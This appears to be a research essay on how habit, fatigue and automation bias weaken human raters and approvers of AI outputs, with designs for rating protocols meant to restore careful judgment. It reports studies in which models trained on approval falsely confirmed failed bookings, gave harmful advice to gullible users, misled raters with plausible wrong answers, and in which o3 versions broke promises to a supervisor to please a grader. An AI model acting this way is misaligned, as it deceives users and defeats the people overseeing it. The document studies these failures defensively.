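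*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people in which chatbots with hidden aims could sway financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots that were also given a set of established psychological tactics did about as well as those with only a hidden aim. But the experimenters had told the chatbots what to aim for. These three studies show that people are open to such influence, but not that a system would learn to use it when its developers were only trying to make it helpful.

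### Training on the approval of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to steer people's habitual responses from approval alone. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Other language models simulated the users, because exposing real people to the results would have been expensive and possibly harmful.

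In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for something harmful, and the chatbot learned to give it.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Each user had a short background description, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers and everyone else appropriate ones.

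Simple arithmetic shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose that gameable users approve 90 per cent of harmful answers and 30 per cent of appropriate ones, while other users approve 10 and 80 per cent. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the average approval for each policy is

Appropriate for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

Harmful for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

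Harmful for gameable users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

The targeted policy is only slightly better overall, but the reward does not penalize targeting. The policy needs only a cue that separates the two groups. Williams and colleagues found that the cue did not have to mention gullibility, and that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the targeting.

Removing the behaviour was difficult. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it replaced false confirmations with attempts to talk the user out of booking, which are harder to spot.

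The important question about habit is whether a system could tell that a person had stopped deliberating. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. It cannot distinguish a fatigued or habitual rater from a fresh one. Raters who chat with the model before judging it are an exception, since the conversation can reveal something about them.

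An agent that asks for approval is better placed to adapt. Its record of the session may show how many requests the user has approved and whether she ever asks questions. If developers trained agents on finished tasks, and users became easier to persuade after approving a long run of requests, an agent could use that record as a cue. This is an inference from results with simulated therapy users. Nobody has shown an agent learning to do this with real approvers.

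### Wrong answers that raters believe

An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), seemed to show that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading real people. The researchers gave 35 readers three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, and ten student programmers ten minutes to judge a program. Some of the answers and programs came from a model before RLHF, and others from the same model afterwards.

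RLHF raised people's approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely changed how often the outputs were right. The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. People's approval of its wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. Approval of wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and wrote programs that were harder to read.

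The raters' extra mistakes after RLHF probably came from outputs that were harder to check, rather than from less effort or habit. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. All the raters earned more for correct judgments.

The programmers' checking did resemble habit in one way, because they often began by looking for familiar kinds of mistake. The trained model made fewer of those mistakes. A checking routine could become habitual with practice, and a system that avoided the mistakes it covers would then pass more easily. But looking for common mistakes first is also sensible when there are ten minutes to check.

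Later work has undermined the claim about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good, and the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

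Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, so they did not reproduce the original result, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result did not depend only on the shortened stories. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that the programming prompts were often cut short too.

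Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is a weak defence of an experiment presented as standard RLHF, but it suggests how habit could matter. A reward model that isn't given the story resembles one trained on the labels of raters who never open it. If practised raters had stopped checking sources, their labels would contain little information about whether a source supports an answer, and training would be more likely to favour answers that merely sound right. This selection wouldn't require the model to know anything about its raters.

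Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems. They doubt that it happens much with paid raters in a properly built pipeline.

### Aiming to please the grader

A model shaped by selection may never form a representation of the people or programs that score it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for models that do form one. This is hard to test because a model that aims to satisfy its grader will behave like one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend. Asking the model about its aims or telling it what the grader likes is also unreliable, since it may recognise the test.

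The researchers instead changed what the model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read the reverse. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they needed it to finish the task. The measure of reward-seeking is

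Gap = P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty)

The models came from different stages of one training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time under one belief and 24 per cent under the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late version, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points.

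Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others. Later versions' reaction when the documents set users against leadership changed comparatively little, which suggests that they had not just absorbed the documents better. Anthropic also found signs that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was aware of being graded. These signs appeared in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

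The grader in these experiments was an automatic code checker, which can't get tired or form habits. In RLHF, the immediate grader is the reward model, so a reward-seeking model might target the reward model's quirks and exploit the raters' habits only through those quirks. With approval prompts, a person grades directly, and a model with accurate beliefs about that person could use those beliefs. There is no evidence yet that any model believes its raters have stopped paying attention and acts on that belief.

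The same method could test this. One copy of a model would read documents describing raters who open every source, and another would read about raters who rarely do. If the second copy invented more sources, that would indicate that its honesty depends on how diligent it believes raters are. The o3 results make this outcome plausible, because those models acted on beliefs they had picked up from documents during training.

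### Habits or ordinary mistakes

An exploited error should count as habitual only if it becomes more common with practice and persists when the person knows better. Errors that people would also make after careful thought, however serious, do not support the claim that AI systems could exploit raters' habits.

| Task | What the system exploited | Would deliberation have prevented it? | Practice per person |
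|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Rewards that people did not see | Probably not | About 100 choices |
| Stop signals | Presses when a rare symbol appeared | Yes, given enough time | 350 trials |
| Trust game | Trust built by early repayments | Only partly | 10 rounds |
| Trivia teams | Trust built by early accuracy | Only partly | 25 rounds |
| Altered explanations | Misleading reasons for a recommendation | Sometimes | 15 decisions |
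| Wrong answers about stories | Arguments that sounded right | Perhaps, with time to read the story | Not compared |

Only the stop-signal task clearly involves a response that people would have corrected on reflection, and it had the smallest effect. The larger effects came from controlling what people knew. A system can do this without relying on habit, for example by hiding a failed booking. This counts against the idea that habit is the main weakness for an AI system to exploit.

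But these experiments may underestimate the effect of habit. People didn't practice for weeks in any of them, so they were unlikely to reveal a weakness that takes weeks to develop. Habit could also make the other weaknesses worse. A rater who always opened the story would catch some false arguments, but if practice led her to stop opening it, a system could more easily exploit gaps in her knowledge.

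### How to test whether practice makes raters more exploitable

An experiment would first need to separate exploitability from general leniency. Suppose that an optimiser adjusts some outputs to win approval without improving them. After n earlier items, a rater's exploitability is

E(n) = P(approves adjusted output) − P(approves unadjusted output of equal quality)

If the argument from habit is right, E should grow with n. Suppose approval rises from 50 to 75 per cent for unadjusted outputs and from 60 to 85 per cent for adjusted ones. The rater has become more lenient, but E, the gap between the two rates, is still 10 points. In log-odds, the same gap has grown from 0.41 to 0.64. Because the result depends on the scale, the researchers would have to choose one before seeing the data, especially if nearly everything gets approved.

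They should assign people at random to long or brief practice, because raters who stay in a job for months may differ from those who leave. Both groups should take the test in the morning, when rested, with the same share of bad outputs and the same knowledge of how common they are. Otherwise tiredness or different expectations could look like an effect of practice. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in E from 10 to 20 points, they would need up to about 780 independent judgments of each kind of output from each group, or roughly 3,100 in all. They would need more if the same people made repeated judgments.

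Researchers could extend Dezfouli's comparison of swapped adversaries by training one optimiser on the judgments of new raters and another on those of practised raters, then testing both on each group. If practice creates a new weakness, the second optimiser should do better than the first on practised raters but not on new ones. If both work equally well on everyone, the system is probably exploiting a weakness that raters had before they practised.

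A rise in E would still not prove that the optimiser was exploiting a habit. The researchers would have to run the new-guideline test described earlier, telling both practised and new raters to ignore the cue that the optimiser was using. If habit is the cause, the practised raters should still be more exploitable than the new ones, mainly when they hurry. A third group could judge the same outputs with unlimited time and full access to the sources. If they also approved the adjusted outputs, the optimiser would have found an error that deliberation doesn't prevent.

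## Rating designs meant to restore deliberation

An employer can change how raters work without waiting for those experiments. Whether a change helps will depend on why the raters judge badly. For example, a break may help a tired rater, but it won't help one who skims because careful reading lowers her pay.

Few researchers have compared designs for rating AI outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of rating screens "more of an art than a science". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changes to the interface and to people's training altered the preferences people expressed, even when the underlying reward stayed the same. But a design that changes the labels doesn't necessarily improve them. Much of the evidence below comes from computer security, medicine and visual search, where researchers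 usually know the right answer.

### Warnings that change their appearance

Habits depend on cues, so one remedy is to change the cue. The best test of this involves security warnings, which people hardly notice after seeing them repeatedly. This weakening response is called habituation, and it differs from a habit, in which a person reacts to the warning by clicking. Someone who dismisses every box unread may be showing both.

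In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students who installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to delete photos, record audio at any time, sell browsing data or charge a credit card, and everyone passed a quiz on these rules. One group always saw the same warning, while the other saw one whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with an animation.

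At first, students rejected 87 per cent of the apps that broke the rules. By the end, they rejected 55 per cent with the unchanging warning and 76 per cent with the varied one. The researchers estimated that each unchanging warning lowered the log-odds of rejecting a risky app by 0.027, and each varied warning by 0.012. Students saw only about five warnings a day, but over 15 days, about 71 unchanging warnings would lower the log-odds by 1.9, enough to reduce a rejection rate of 89 per cent to 54 per cent.

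This is close to what an approver does. The students still wanted to avoid the risky permissions, and afterwards rated their concern about them at 6 out of 7. But they also needed three apps a day, and they may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules. A day without warnings roughly doubled the odds of rejection, though the effect was only just significant. A habit shouldn't fade overnight, so some of the decline probably came from lost attention.

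People can also learn to ignore a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* describes an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a single security warning, which the researchers attribute to the resemblance between the two rather than to fatigue. Three further experiments, in a later study with the same title, showed that making the warning look different or require a different response reduced the carry-over. An approval prompt for a dangerous command should therefore differ from the usual box by more than a red icon. It could require a different action, such as dragging a slider.

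Designers can vary the cues in comparisons too, by changing the layout and randomising which answer appears on which side. They should be more careful about changing how raters enter their choices. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), raters compared pairs of screen designs by pressing keys 1 to 4. The remapping experiments suggest that if designers reassigned those keys every week to break a habit, practised raters would sometimes press the old key by mistake.

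### Delays, retyping and a chance to undo

A delay gives people time to produce the correct response instead of the habitual one. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested delays on people who had just dismissed the same box repeatedly. They asked 872 workers on Mechanical Turk to answer a pop-up box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line in the box showed how many boxes the worker had dismissed. Midway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

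With an ordinary box, 14 per cent of people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow and black raised this only to 15 per cent. When an animated highlight moved to the line and the "Yes" button stayed inactive until it arrived, 59 per cent pressed "No". When people had to retype the line before they could press "Yes", 73 per cent did. The slower boxes were also more annoying, which may have made people keener to escape them and so exaggerated the benefit.

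Longer delays may not add much. In another of the team's experiments, people decided whether to give an online game access to their computer. Adding five seconds to the delay reduced approvals of harmless and dangerous requests equally, so it made people less willing to approve requests without making them more discerning. As in Hardwick's race between responses, waiting longer adds nothing once the correct response has had time to form, unless the person uses the extra time to read.

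Any new step can become routine. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared people who had seen the box many times with people who had seen it less. With an ordinary box, heavier repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. It also weakened some of the special designs, but not the two that made people interact with the changing text. Making people interact with the information therefore seems to stay effective longer than a pause or a bright colour, at least over a few minutes, but these experiments did not test months of use.

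An approval prompt could require the user to type the name of the folder that the command would delete. Doing this 50 times a day would be too tedious, so the requirement should apply only to actions that the user cannot reverse. It also works only if the prompt names the folder. Someone who carefully retypes "python3 setup.py", the example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, still won't know what the command does.

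An undo button is less irritating, and it would help raters who click by mistake or before they have finished looking, though not those who never saw the error. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, letting people correct an answer reduced their misses of rare targets in one set of experiments, but later work found only a marginal benefit when the search was difficult.

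If-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, attach a new response to an old cue. A rater might decide in advance, "If only one answer has headings, I will read the other one first." The plan takes almost no effort, and it would do no harm if reading the plain answer first became a habit too. But the rater has to know which cue is misleading her, and a habitual rater may not. An employer would have to check whether her choices change, because she could remember the plan without following it.

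### Making careful work pay

For the skimmer in the earlier example, reading both answers means giving up about $1.88 in earnings. Suppose the employer checks a share k of items against expert ratings, careful reading raises his chance of being right by a, and each correct answer on a checked item earns a bonus b. Reading pays only if

k × a × b > $1.88

With 5 per cent of items checked and a 30-point gain in accuracy, the bonus would have to exceed $125, which few employers would offer. If the rater earns an hourly wage instead, he loses no income by taking extra minutes, and the bonus can be small because it only has to make the effort worthwhile. But a rater paid by the hour can work slowly without working carefully, so the employer would still need some items with known answers.

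*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the monitoring and pay of preference raters as a design problem. It notes that employers struggle to decide how much careful work is worth because the link between label quality and the trained model's performance is unclear. No trial with preference raters has yet shown that hourly pay produces better labels than payment by the task, so the case for hourly pay rests on arithmetic and on what workers say about their incentives.

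A "cannot judge" button helps raters who would otherwise have to guess. Ghafouri and colleagues note that answers to opinion surveys shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". Ratings of the ibuprofen answers could shift in the same way. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters know enough to judge and choose the better answer 80 per cent of the time, while the other 30 know nothing and choose the worse answer because it has headings. The better answer gets 56 per cent of the votes. If the 30 could decline, it would get 80 per cent.

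A tired or lazy rater might decline to judge pair after pair. Not paying for declined pairs would solve that problem, but raters would go back to guessing. A better check is to include some easy pairs that anyone on the project should be able to judge, and track how often each rater declines them.

### Separating accuracy from style

A single choice between two answers doesn't record the rater's reasons. A rater who likes answer B's layout but suspects that its medical advice is wrong has to combine both opinions in one choice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a system that asks raters to score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format before they compare the pair. Developers can then limit how much a good format compensates for a factual error. However, a general good impression of an answer may still influence every score,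 and the paper describes its rating screen without comparing it with an ordinary one.

The evidence is better for telling raters beforehand what to look for. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons in different ways, then measured how much each set improved a reward model. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also saw guidelines and a description of the task and the qualities it called for, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. The largest improvement came from giving raters tools for checking facts, which more deliberation could not have replaced.

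In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make careful comparison easier. Their interface splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links claims that the two answers share. In a trial, 160 people each judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one. With the new interface, they agreed with the existing labels 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent with the ordinary one. They also took 18 seconds longer per pair, or an extra hour over 200 pairs.

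That improvement is worth more than it looks. If errors are random, the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better is roughly proportional to

1 / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the share of correct labels. Moving from 61.6 to 66.3 per cent roughly halves the number needed. But the trial tells us little about habit. Ten comparisons are too few to form one, and Shi and colleagues had removed pairs that differed much in length, so their raters had little opportunity to favour the longer answer. They also say that the interface suits factual comparisons better than judgments of tone or style.

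### Shorter sessions, breaks and rotation

The evidence for breaks comes from people watching for faint signals, as in Mackworth's experiments, not from raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if a rater's condition affects her labels, working conditions are a technical matter as well as an ethical one. They also warn that the usual test of a reward model can hide this effect. Developers usually test the model on labels held back from training, but if the same tired people produced those labels, a model that copies their mistakes will score better.

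A five-minute break after every 25 minutes of work takes up a sixth of the working time, so the employer gets a sixth fewer labels for the same wages. By the formula above, the breaks make up for this loss if they raise accuracy from 65 to about 66.4 per cent. That improvement is small enough to make breaks worth trying. To find out whether they help, the employer could vary their timing at random and compare how many planted errors raters catch just before and just after them.

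Rotating raters between tasks is less straightforward. Moving a rater from comparing answers to checking sources may refresh her, but if the new screen looks much like the old one, she could carry over her old habits. Rotation can also be too frequent. People in the two-step experiments kept planning under mental load only after two days of practice, so a rater who gets a new project every week may always be spending most of her attention on remembering the instructions. Alternating between two or three familiar tasks during the day avoids this.

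### Planted errors

Airports use planted targets to keep screeners looking for things that almost never appear. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away that the threat was artificial. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

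Planted errors work partly by making bad items more common. In the earlier signal-detection example, a rater with a d′ of 2 caught 23 per cent of errors when 3 per cent of items were bad. If her employer added about eight planted errors to every 100 ordinary items, roughly 10 per cent of the items she saw would be bad, and she should catch 46 per cent of them. She would also wrongly flag 1.8 per cent of harmless items instead of 0.3 per cent.

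Laboratory results are encouraging but more modest. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 students searched for a T among Ls or an O among Qs. Planted targets with feedback raised detection of other targets from 68 to 75.6 per cent. The students looked first at items that resembled the target the experimenters had planted most often, but they didn't inspect more of the display. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from feedback alone.

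In another experiment, some students saw planted targets of only one kind, and they got no better at finding the other kind. Similarly, if an employer plants only wrong dates, raters may become good at spotting those but still miss invented sources. The planted errors therefore have to resemble the real ones, including new kinds that appear as models change.

Raters may also learn to recognise what the employer has planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners judged 600 planted images from their own airport. By their ratings, 34 per cent of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The airport's screeners had caught 88 per cent of planted threats. If they caught all the suspicious-looking ones, their rate on the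 rest was (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 82 per cent. Bonuses based on the overall rate would partly reward skill at spotting fakes.

Not every study supports planted items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that planted items do not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. *When experience does not promote expertise* found no support for using feedback to stop people missing rare fake identity cards, because explicit feedback also shifted how readily they reported a fake. It is unclear which result applies to AI outputs. Finding an invented source is probably more like checking an identity card than finding a T, since the rater has to compare details and can't see the error at a glance.

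Other ways of making people search more fully have done worse. According to the study of planted targets, earlier researchers tried showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at, splitting the display in two, and delaying the response. None of these removed the problem. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove it, because they could not answer "absent". But when researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, people began to miss rare targets again. An agent could similarly ask its user which of ten commands looks riskiest. The user would probably look at all ten, but might still allow the one she picked.

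The closest example among raters is the WarBias app, whose users caught 80 per cent of the planted errors. But the project had no comparison group without planted errors, so we don't know how much the planted errors improved the reviewing of ordinary items.

### Repeated items

An employer can check consistency more cheaply by showing a rater comparisons she has already judged, because nobody has to know the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several versions of this check. If a rater gives a different answer to an identical item, she may have had no real preference. If her choice changes with the wording, she may have made up her mind on the spot, and if it changes when the answers swap sides, she may be choosing by position.

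These checks miss a rater who always prefers the longer answer. They also miss two raters who mean different things by "helpful", if one consistently rewards information and the other consistently rewards kindness. The employer would need to ask them how they understand the word. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every rating would cost too much and suggest repeating a small subset. A gap of at least a week between ratings makes sense, because a rater who remembers her first answer can give it again.

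### Committing to an answer first

People often accept an AI's suggestion without working out their own answer. Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts this, a method designers borrowed from medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was sometimes wrong.

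Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Others waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but they still made some mistakes they would have avoided without the AI. The designs that reduced mistakes most were also the least liked. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't.

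The last result is discouraging, since a satisficing rater is unlikely to enjoy the extra thought. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among those who least enjoy thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

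When a rater compares two answers, neither comes with a recommendation, so the equivalent step would be to write down what a good answer needs before reading either. For the ibuprofen question, a rater might write, "Does it mix with blood pressure tablets?" She would then have something to look for besides headings. If she doesn't know enough to write anything, she has a good reason to press "cannot judge". No one has tested this version with preference raters, and a rater in a hurry could bypass it by typing "must be accurate" every time.

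Employers often ask for reasons after the choice instead. The raters of screen designs mentioned earlier wrote two or three sentences about a choice they had already made, had to name specific features such as spacing or colour, and could change their minds. The chance to reconsider may be useful, but the reasons are weak evidence of deliberation, because Wu's participants readily justified answers they had rejected. Marking the sentence that decided her choice would be harder for a rater to fake. She could still mark one at random, but the employer could check whether it was relevant.

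### Fewer and larger approvals

Approvers may judge better if they make fewer decisions, each covering more actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single prompts, although they may have good reasons for treating the two differently. Grouping commands also raises the share of decisions that involve a bad one. If one command in 50 is bad, about 18 per cent of groups of ten will contain at least one bad command. By the same signal-detection rule, an approver with a d′ of 2 would catch 17 per cent of bad commands when judging them one at a time, but 60 per cent of the groups that contain any. This assumes that she can judge a group as well as a single command, which is optimistic because one bad command is easy to overlook among nine good ones.

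A plan also doesn't settle which commands the agent will run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, more than half of the comments on what would persuade respondents to give agents more freedom were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, visible or reversible. If an agent can delete files only inside one folder, and the user can restore them, a bad deletion would do limited damage, so she can approve a plan without approving every command in it.

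Telling people to be careful looks like a poor substitute. In the same survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they use agents more, but the survey gives no sign that knowing about the danger makes people more careful.

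### An example for 200 comparisons a day

The following protocol is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. At five minutes each, 200 comparisons take almost 17 hours, so four raters do 50 each, made up of 40 new pairs and 10 checks.

| Element | Reason | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answers appear, the rater writes one line on what a good answer must get right | Gives her something to look for besides length and headings | Meal choices with AI advice, with a failure in psychiatric decisions |
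| The answers first appear as plain text, on random sides, for an accuracy rating, then with formatting for a style rating | Removes headings as a cue but still records whether people like them | Security warnings for changing cues; no comparison for separate ratings |
| A paid "cannot judge" button | Stops raters from guessing by appearance | Opinion surveys |
| On ten items chosen at random, the rater marks the sentence that decided her accuracy rating | Forces contact with the text, without becoming a step in every comparison | Pop-up boxes |
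| Hourly pay without a timer, and a monthly bonus for catching planted errors | Makes careful reading affordable | Arithmetic and workers' accounts |
| Blocks of five comparisons, then a five-minute paid break, with other work for the rest of the day | Limits lapses of attention | Watching for rare signals |
| Five planted errors of varied kinds, with feedback | Keeps errors from seeming too rare | Visual search and airports |
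| Three repeats from at least a week earlier, with sides swapped | Reveals random answers and a preference for one side | Existing rating datasets |
| Two equally good pairs that differ in length | Shows whether a preference for length grows with practice | None yet |

Each rater would spend just under five hours a day on this work, including breaks. At the median wage of $15 an hour, the four raters would cost about $295 a day for 160 new labels. That is $1.84 a label before bonuses, compared with the $1.25 the skimmer's employer pays.

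The employer shouldn't read much into one day's results. A rater who usually catches 80 per cent of planted errors will miss at least two of her five on about a quarter of days by chance. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in how often raters choose the longer answer would require 390 labels from each period. The pairs that differ in length provide eight labels a day across the team, so collecting that many would take about ten weeks per period.

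The employer could test whether the extra cost is justified by randomly assigning raters to this protocol or the ordinary one, giving both groups the same pairs, and having experts judge which answers are better. Detecting an improvement as large as the one Shi and colleagues found would take roughly 1,600 independent labels from each group. The four raters could produce that many in ten working days, but the experts would probably need much longer.

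## Machine help for raters, and the habit of deferring to it

Under the protocol in the last section, each rater makes 50 careful judgments a day. Developers could let machines make the routine judgments and save people's attention for the rest. A critic model can point out possible faults in an output before a rater judges it. An AI judge, which is a language model, can replace the human rater entirely. An automatic screen can settle the cases it scores with high confidence and pass only the doubtful ones to people.

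All of these would reduce repetition, but a rater who sees a machine's opinion on every item could develop a new habit of agreeing with it.

### Critiques written by a model

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic model that OpenAI built from GPT-4. It read a programming question and the code ChatGPT wrote in answer, quoted suspicious lines and explained what was wrong with them. To train and test it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one.

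CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. These reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they helped mainly by removing the bad ones.

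OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, raters who saw the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6 per cent of "flawless" answers as heavily. The critic probably found errors that people had missed, but the 24 per cent figure covers only answers it had objected to, and some raters may simply have believed it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases while removing some human ones.

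Newer models still invent faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Three AI reviewers raised more significant points than the top-rated human reviewers, but their points were correct less often, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Readers of such critiques still have to work out which points to reject.

### What happened when raters got help

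In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DxHF, tested help on a wider range of oversight tasks, including spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and lies by language models. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted.

Unaided, people were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, on 65.3 per cent. Some raters then chose from Sonnet's three likeliest answers, each with a short reason, and their accuracy was 61.7 per cent. This small difference hides two large ones. A group's accuracy is

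P(AI right) × P(people right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(people right | AI wrong)

Without help: 0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 ≈ 0.625

With help: 0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 ≈ 0.617

With help, people agreed more often with Sonnet's correct answers, but their accuracy fell from 37 to 21 per cent on the items Sonnet got wrong, which are the ones people are there to catch. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent.

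The other kind of help resembled the proposal that machines should do the routine part. Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36 to 22 per cent. On one dataset, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions the rater had none left to answer. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the fall.

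Help can also work well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checking legal cases against a list of requirements were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an assistant that cited the documents, and finished most checks 24 to 34 per cent faster. Unlike a bare verdict, a citation gives the reviewer something to look up.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer, which would cancel the benefit of having a person involved. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders have the same worry about staff who check models that are usually right.

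The best recent evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). People checked the accuracy of sentences that Gemini had written. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups of raters, then compared the groups on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

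Raters who saw the automated fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86 per cent of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71 per cent for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right on 79 per cent of the sentences it had judged correctly, and did no worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged.

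A rater can still have good reason to defer to an AI that makes mistakes. Suppose that the AI is right 88 per cent of the time, the rater is right 75 per cent of the time, and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Her labels will be most accurate if she always agrees with it, but she will then correct none of its errors, which makes her useless as a check on the AI.

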